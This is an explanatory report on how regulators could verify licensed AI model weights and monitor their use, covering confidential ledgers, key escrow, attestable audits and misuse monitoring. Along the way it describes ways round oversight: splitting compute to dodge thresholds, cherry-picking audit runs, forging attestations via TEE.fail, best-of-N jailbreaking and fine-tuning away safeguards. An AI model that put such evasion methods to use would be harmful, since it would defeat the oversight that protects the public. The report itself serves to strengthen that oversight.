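At the Istanbul site, a gateway between the machines and the bank's office network could also serve as an independent meter. Every response would have to pass through it, so an auditor could compare the traffic with the total the bank had committed to. However, the bank would have to store every prompt and answer until the audit ended, and it chose a local model largely to keep that material under control.

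So far the gateway exists only as a design, and the figures are calculations. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link often carries 100 gigabits. The design also assumes that somebody guards the building well enough to rule out another cable or a hidden radio. The gateway does not stop hidden computation inside the cluster, and Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared hardware out of scope.

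A stolen copy running on an undeclared machine would not pass through a gateway or be metered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, although power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. A few servers running a stolen model in an office building would probably not stand out.

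## What safety and compute rules need to see, and how hidden records can be opened

A confidential ledger hides licence records from competitors, but a regulator who sees only commitments and hidden transfers cannot enforce anything. Somebody must be able to open at least part of the records. How much depends on what the regulator needs to check, and most checks require far less than full access.

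### Six questions about a licensed site

An overseer might ask six things about the bank in Istanbul:

| Question | Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights, and where? | A fact fixed in advance | The Istanbul site has a licence for January |
| Does the law bar the holder from having them? | A fact fixed in advance, checked against a changing list | The bank is not on a sanctions list |
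| How much computation does one company use across its sites? | An aggregate | All the bank's sites together stay below a limit |
| Did the model pass its safety tests? | A fact fixed in advance | The licensed file reached the agreed score |
| Is anyone misusing the model? | Content | Forty harmless-looking prompts that together plan a cyberattack |
| What happened in an incident? | Content and the records around it | The prompts, the account that sent them and the model version |

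The developer or the site can commit to a fixed fact when the licence starts and prove it later. A site can also prove a total without showing the entries behind it. Cryptography can therefore settle much of the argument over licences, bans, totals and tests. Privacy and oversight conflict mainly over misuse and incidents, because nobody can commit in advance to whether a prompt will be harmful. A person or a program has to read it.

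### Opening an account with its view key

The simplest way to open a record is to hand over the account's view key. In Engelmann and colleagues' system, this key reveals the type and amount of every token the account has received, but not who sent them. For a receive-only account this is the full history, since no tokens leave it. For an ordinary account it can mislead, because a reseller that has sold all its licences still appears to have them.

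The regulator also needs the licence terms and the salts, without which the token types are meaningless numbers. If it also has a list of which account belongs to which site, it can see who has a licence, for which model, and whether the developer has withdrawn it. The key does not reveal prompts or test results, and it shows use only if the site sends use tokens to that account.

Checking many sites this way takes little computing time. If 10,000 sites each received one token a month, and each transfer also created a change output, the ledger would gain 240,000 outputs a year. A regulator with all 10,000 view keys would have to test every output with every key, or 2.4 billion tests. At the 260,000 tests a second that Engelmann and colleagues measured, one server would need about two and a half hours for a year's outputs. A ledger shared with other industries would take much longer.

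A view key is dangerous because it never expires and its use leaves no trace. Anyone can download a public ledger, so neither the bank nor the developer would notice if an employee of the regulator copied the key and sold it. A stolen file of 10,000 keys would reveal the whole licensing business, including every future renewal, though the buyer could not take any tokens or decrypt the weights.

Monthly licences can limit the damage if the site opens a new account for each month, because the key for June then reveals only June. The bank might then conceal an account from the regulator, but the developer knows where it sent each licence and can supply the full list of accounts.

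### Dividing a key among custodians

Some records should stay closed unless something goes wrong. The site can place a key to these records in escrow, which means depositing it with someone who may use it only under agreed conditions. A single custodian could abuse the key and would be an attractive target for thieves, so dividing it among several custodians is safer.

A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 hides the key in a straight line. Take the key pair from the earlier Schnorr example, in which the secret key was 7 and the public key was 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. The bank divides the secret among three custodians so that any two can recover it:

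1. The bank picks a random slope, 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. It keeps the remainders on division by 11, because the powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps. The shares are 10, 2 and 5.
2. It also publishes 2³ = 8, so that the custodians can check their shares.
3. The first custodian calculates 2¹⁰, which leaves 12 on division by 23, and compares it with 13 × 8, which also leaves 12. The share therefore belongs to the bank's real key.
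4. If the custodians later have to open the account, any two of them can find the line. Shares 10 and 2 give a slope of −8, which is 3 on division by 11, and 10 − 3 = 7.

The check in the third step, a later addition to Shamir's method, stops the bank from depositing a useless number. It works because the bank's public key is already tied to the account.

Choosing the custodians is a political problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a state can have power over AI computation through the location of the machines or the nationality of the provider or chip maker. A Claude installation in Istanbul would be on Turkish territory, but its provider and chip maker would be American. The bank might accept its own supervisor, an independent auditor and a Turkish court as custodians, because no foreign government could easily compel two of them, but an American regulator might find the same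 arrangement useless.

Custodians should also record each opening. They could enter it in a transparency log and notify the bank, delaying the notice if it would warn a suspect. Anthropic has a similar practice for retained conversations from its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

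Escrow can cover prompts as well as licences. The bank would store its prompts and answers in encrypted form, post a commitment to each day's file, and divide each day's key among the custodians. After an incident on 4 May, the custodians could open only that day's file and check it against the commitment to confirm that nobody had altered it since the commitment was posted. Of these methods, this is the best for reconstructing an incident but the most dangerous if thieves get the keys, because the files contain clients' affairs and not just the bank's purchases.

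### Proving one fact to one checker

A site can answer some questions without giving anyone a key. The parts system already includes a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only the chosen checker because the checker could have made the proof themselves.

A designated-verifier proof protects the bank against leaks, but it is almost useless in court. If the regulator accuses the bank of running an unlicensed copy, a judge cannot tell which of them produced the proof. The regulator can use these proofs for routine checks, but an enforcement case needs either a proof that anyone can verify or an opened record.

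Customer checks raise a similar conflict, because the ledger hides recipients and sanctions law prohibits dealing with certain ones. A holder can prove that it is not on a list without revealing its name. Suppose each company has a number signed by a company registry, and the sanctions list contains 120, 340 and 510. A holder with the number 400 can prove two things about its hidden number:

- It is greater than one entry on the list and smaller than another.
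- Those two entries are neighbours in the list, so no entry lies between them.

The proof does not reveal the number or the two neighbours it lies between. The holder has to produce a new proof when the list changes, which fits well with monthly renewal.

But the proof covers only the names on the list. American sanctions also apply to companies at least half owned by listed parties, even if the companies themselves aren't listed. A shell company owned by a listed party could therefore give a valid proof. Finding the real owner requires documents and investigation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes customer checks for computing services that would cover beneficial owners, key staff and the stated purpose.

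Hidden recipients matter less for weight licences than for tradable parts licences, because a developer that signs a contract and ships encrypted weights knows who its customer is, even if the public does not. The regulator mainly needs evidence that the developer checked the customer. Resale would change this, since a token could pass through several owners the developer never met, but making licences non-transferable avoids the problem.

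### Adding up one company's use

Unlinkable accounts make it hard to add up each company's compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives an example from a RAND model of how someone might avoid a reporting threshold. The training run for BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and its developer could have presented it as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. With 58 unlinkable accounts on a confidential ledger, each job would look like the work of a different customer.

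A regulator can multiply a company's usage commitments to get a commitment to the total. It only has to know which commitments come from the same company. One solution is to give every company a secret number when it registers. Each month, the company's sites hash this number together with the month and send the resulting tag to the regulator with their usage commitments. All the company's sites produce the same tag, so the regulator can group their commitments, and the company then proves that the total is below the limit. The tag changes every month, so nobody can use it to follow the company for years.

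The registry would have to prevent a company from registering each subsidiary separately, which again requires knowing who owns whom. The regulator would also need every developer to use the same registry, because a customer can license models from several developers. For cloud computing, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a simpler proposal by Egan and Heim. Providers would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code. This also leaves gaps if providers do not share their counts, but it needs no new cryptography. It is probably the better place to start for a domestic regulator with powers over the providers.

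### Linking a weight digest to a test result

A weight digest identifies a file without saying anything about how the model behaves. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a way to attach a test result to it while keeping the file secret:

1. An auditing program with public code runs in a trusted execution environment and loads the secret weights.
2. It hashes the file and runs an agreed test, such as one that measures resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads).
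3. It produces a certificate with the digest, the test settings and the score, which the hardware signs.
4. At the customer's site, open-source serving software hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the digest in its own attestation.
5. The checker compares the two digests. If they match, the running model is the one that received the score.

The developer runs the test once and can use the certificate at every site. For code, Imamura also has protected hardware build the program, so that the certificate for the source code applies to the finished program. Weights do not need this step because the auditor tests the final file.

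A developer can run many audits and show only the good results. Imamura acknowledges this and recommends that the checker prescribe the test settings in advance. That may not be enough if results vary by chance. If an unsafe model passes a noisy test 10% of the time, a developer that runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass. A regulator could also require the audit host to enter every run in a transparency log before the run starts, so that any failures would be visible too.

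The choice of host also matters because someone with physical access to the processor could extract its signing keys and forge certificates. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted the keys of current processors by tapping the memory connection with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The developer has a motive to forge a good score, and a rival hosting the audit would have a motive to steal the weights. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral third party, such as a cloud company with no interest in the outcome. If the chip maker later withdraws trust in the processor's software, the developer has to repeat the audit.

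The certificate contains the plain digest, so publishing the certificate would let anyone with a leaked copy of the file find its test results, even if the licence type is salted. The developer could show certificates only to chosen checkers, or the auditing program could sign a commitment to the digest instead.

Imamura's prototype checks Python code for security flaws and does not test model weights. Auditing a frontier model would require GPUs with protected execution, and a large model would need several. The idea is sound and probably takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of a whole evaluation, but its use for model weights is so far only a sketch.

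### Misuse monitoring behind closed doors

The case for reading content is strong because some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only when a program compares many requests. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable, for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

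The case against monitoring and storing prompts is also strong. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how far privacy laws allow it. Banks and law firms hold information that belongs to their clients, who never agreed to let an AI company store it. Thieves could also steal a store of everyone's prompts, and an abusive government could misuse it.

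Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers as a compromise. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or of work on cyber or biological weapons, and send any warning to the customer. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* calls Private Safety Processing.

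This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a thief with an employee's password. It does little if the bank's management is misusing the model, because the warnings go to the people misusing it. The customer also has to find staff to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security points out, and even an honest customer might fall behind.

A ledger could help here without exposing any prompts. Each day, the monitoring software could post a commitment to the number of serious alerts before the bank's staff see the alerts, so the bank could not later claim there had been none. A supervisor could ask the bank to open the monthly total and explain how it had dealt with each alert. The totals would still depend on how good the detector is, and a false alarm might draw attention to an innocent customer.

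It is less clear what monitoring remains when Claude runs in the customer's own building. Wheatley reports that AI Factories will offer Claude Fable in a limited number of regions, alongside Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Anthropic's retention rule applies to Fable on every platform, so it should apply there too. It covers the other three models only if Anthropic designates them. On Amazon Bedrock, customers have to switch retention on, and the data stays in AWS. The rule does not mention AI Factories, and neither does the announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic made three months before it announced the on-premises product. Until those safeguards are ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention.

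Amazon promises that model providers cannot see customer content on-premises. Anthropic could monitor use without breaking that promise if its detection software ran inside the building and reported only to the customer. This would be a sensible design, but Anthropic's published terms do not establish that AI Factories work this way. A supervisor should ask whether the site keeps prompts, how long it keeps them, and who receives the alerts.

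The model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights in any case. But Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can remove such safeguards, so the developer has good reason to test Oslo's modified model before licensing it.

Retention periods also limit what investigators can reconstruct. If a bank deletes its prompts after 30 days and learns on day 45 that somebody used its model in an attack, the ledger still holds the commitments, but nobody can recover the deleted text from them. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer, so the loss mainly affects misuse that nobody noticed at the time. A longer period would help investigators but would also give thieves more to steal. Escrowed daily keys reduce that risk but do not remove it.

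### Permanent records and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, but a public ledger never deletes anything. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, published draft guidelines that advise against storing personal data on a blockchain if this would conflict with data-protection principles. Under the draft, technical impossibility is no excuse for failing to erase data, and an organisation that cannot meet its duties on a blockchain should choose a different technology.

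Most licence records are not personal data, because they concern companies. But some details may be, such as the name of the administrator who requested a licence, or a use token for each employee's request. The Oslo site should keep these details in its own database, where it can delete them, and put only company-level totals on the ledger.

Commitments make deletion easier than encryption does. Like the toy version, a full-size Pedersen commitment could stand for any value, so once everyone has deleted the hidden number and the random number, even unlimited computing power cannot recover the hidden number. Encrypted data stays readable to anyone who kept a key or who later breaks the encryption.

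The parts system uses both methods, because a view key opens what the commitments hide. Erasing a record would therefore mean deleting every copy of the view key, including those held by regulators and custodians, which gets harder as more people hold copies.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the law requires an organisation to keep. If a regulator required sites to keep logs for incident investigations, the Oslo site could refuse to delete them until the retention period ended. The conflict is therefore manageable if the designers decide in advance what goes on the ledger, but it would be very hard to fix afterwards.

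### What the law required in late 2026

Few existing rules require the kind of register a licence ledger would provide. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act requires developers to provide information about testing and incidents, but not to count the running copies of a model.

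Ansari compared the AI Act with a revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none of them bases duties on the amount of inference. This leaves a gap, because a developer can raise a model's abilities after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, will require automatic logs, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027. EU banks already have to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers for their supervisors, and an ordinary private database is enough for that.

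The 2023 American executive order required developers to report very large training runs and required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

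Controls on chips are firmer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, describes export controls as the hardware measure governments have implemented most fully. They apply mainly at the point of sale and include no technical way to check who later uses a chip or whether the buyer has passed it on. Sanctions law also forbids dealing with prohibited parties. A developer that licensed weights abroad in 2026 therefore had good legal reasons to check its customers, but little reason to report how much they used the model.

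### Six layers for checking an agreement

Rules between rival states would need stronger evidence than a licence register. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features in AI chips log what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
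3. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, check whether the declared work accounts for all the computation.
4. Whistleblower programmes let staff report violations safely.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

The layers are largely independent, and each could in principle verify compliance alone if states built it fully. This is a better basis for trust than a system that relies on hardware, software and ledger entries all working, where one failure can invalidate the result. Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking that declared use is accurate from searching for undeclared use, much as a licence register has to distinguish whether its entries are true from whether the record is complete.

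The layers have different weaknesses. Chip features could give the most detailed view, but inspectors would have to trust the supplier. States could fit taps and sensors to existing machines, but many of the necessary devices are still unbuilt or untested. Programmes that rely on people could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

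Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to computation that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. This protects ordinary users from intrusion but excludes most licensed sites. The Recife site's secret copy in July would be far too small to be covered. The layers that rely on staff are the most likely to work at that scale, since an engineer in Recife might report a server that should have been switched off.

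Verification could also be used to spy or to concentrate power. Baker and colleagues recommend using methods that keep models and data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring device to enforce a rule. The same safeguards make sense for a licence ledger, especially if whoever holds the decryption keys can also shut a site down.

### How ready the tools are

Two studies by Ansari rate 20 mechanisms each on the same four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers chips and data centres, and *Beyond Training* covers the use of finished models. These are the ratings most relevant to licensed weights:

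| Mechanism | Hardware study, April 2026 | Inference study, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records kept by the provider | Currently deployable | Currently deployable |
| Checks on customers' identity | Near-term | Currently deployable for account identity, without full checks on owners |
| Location | Near-term with software methods | Currently deployable for the service region, not the physical chip |
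| Attestation from protected hardware | Requires research | Near-term |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Not rated | Requires research |
| Metering on the chip | Requires research | Not rated |
| Switching off | Requires research if built into the chip | Currently deployable if the provider suspends the service |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Not rated |

The inference study rates 15 of its 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, meaning only that a major provider already sells something suitable. The rating does not establish that the product would satisfy a regulator or resist a determined cheat. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

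The hardware study counted the lack of protection across several GPUs as a central weakness of attestation, but companies have since measured protected servers with eight GPUs. The inference study appeared before FlashProve, but its rating for zero-knowledge proofs still seems fair because these proofs take so much computation.

Ansari also tested the 20 inference mechanisms against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate when the state itself ran the model. In that case 17 failed and three gave partial protection. Those three were attestation from protected hardware, signatures on a model's reasoning and tool calls, and limits on the rate of requests.

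Even the partial ratings seem too high for a state that has decrypted the weights. Ansari argues for rate limits on the grounds that a state needs a commercial platform to reach large scale, but an intelligence agency may need only a few servers. A signature can show that an answer came from the developer's service, but an agency running its own copy doesn't need that proof. Attestation may prevent the theft, but it doesn't help once the weights have been stolen.

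For chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests a more realistic standard than perfect security. Under that standard, cheating should cost a company more than complying, and a state that tampers with its chips should leave evidence for inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on similar evidence in nuclear inspections. The standard works less well for weights. An inspector who finds a damaged chip can order a closer search of the site, but a state that has copied a model can keep using it after the inspector leaves.
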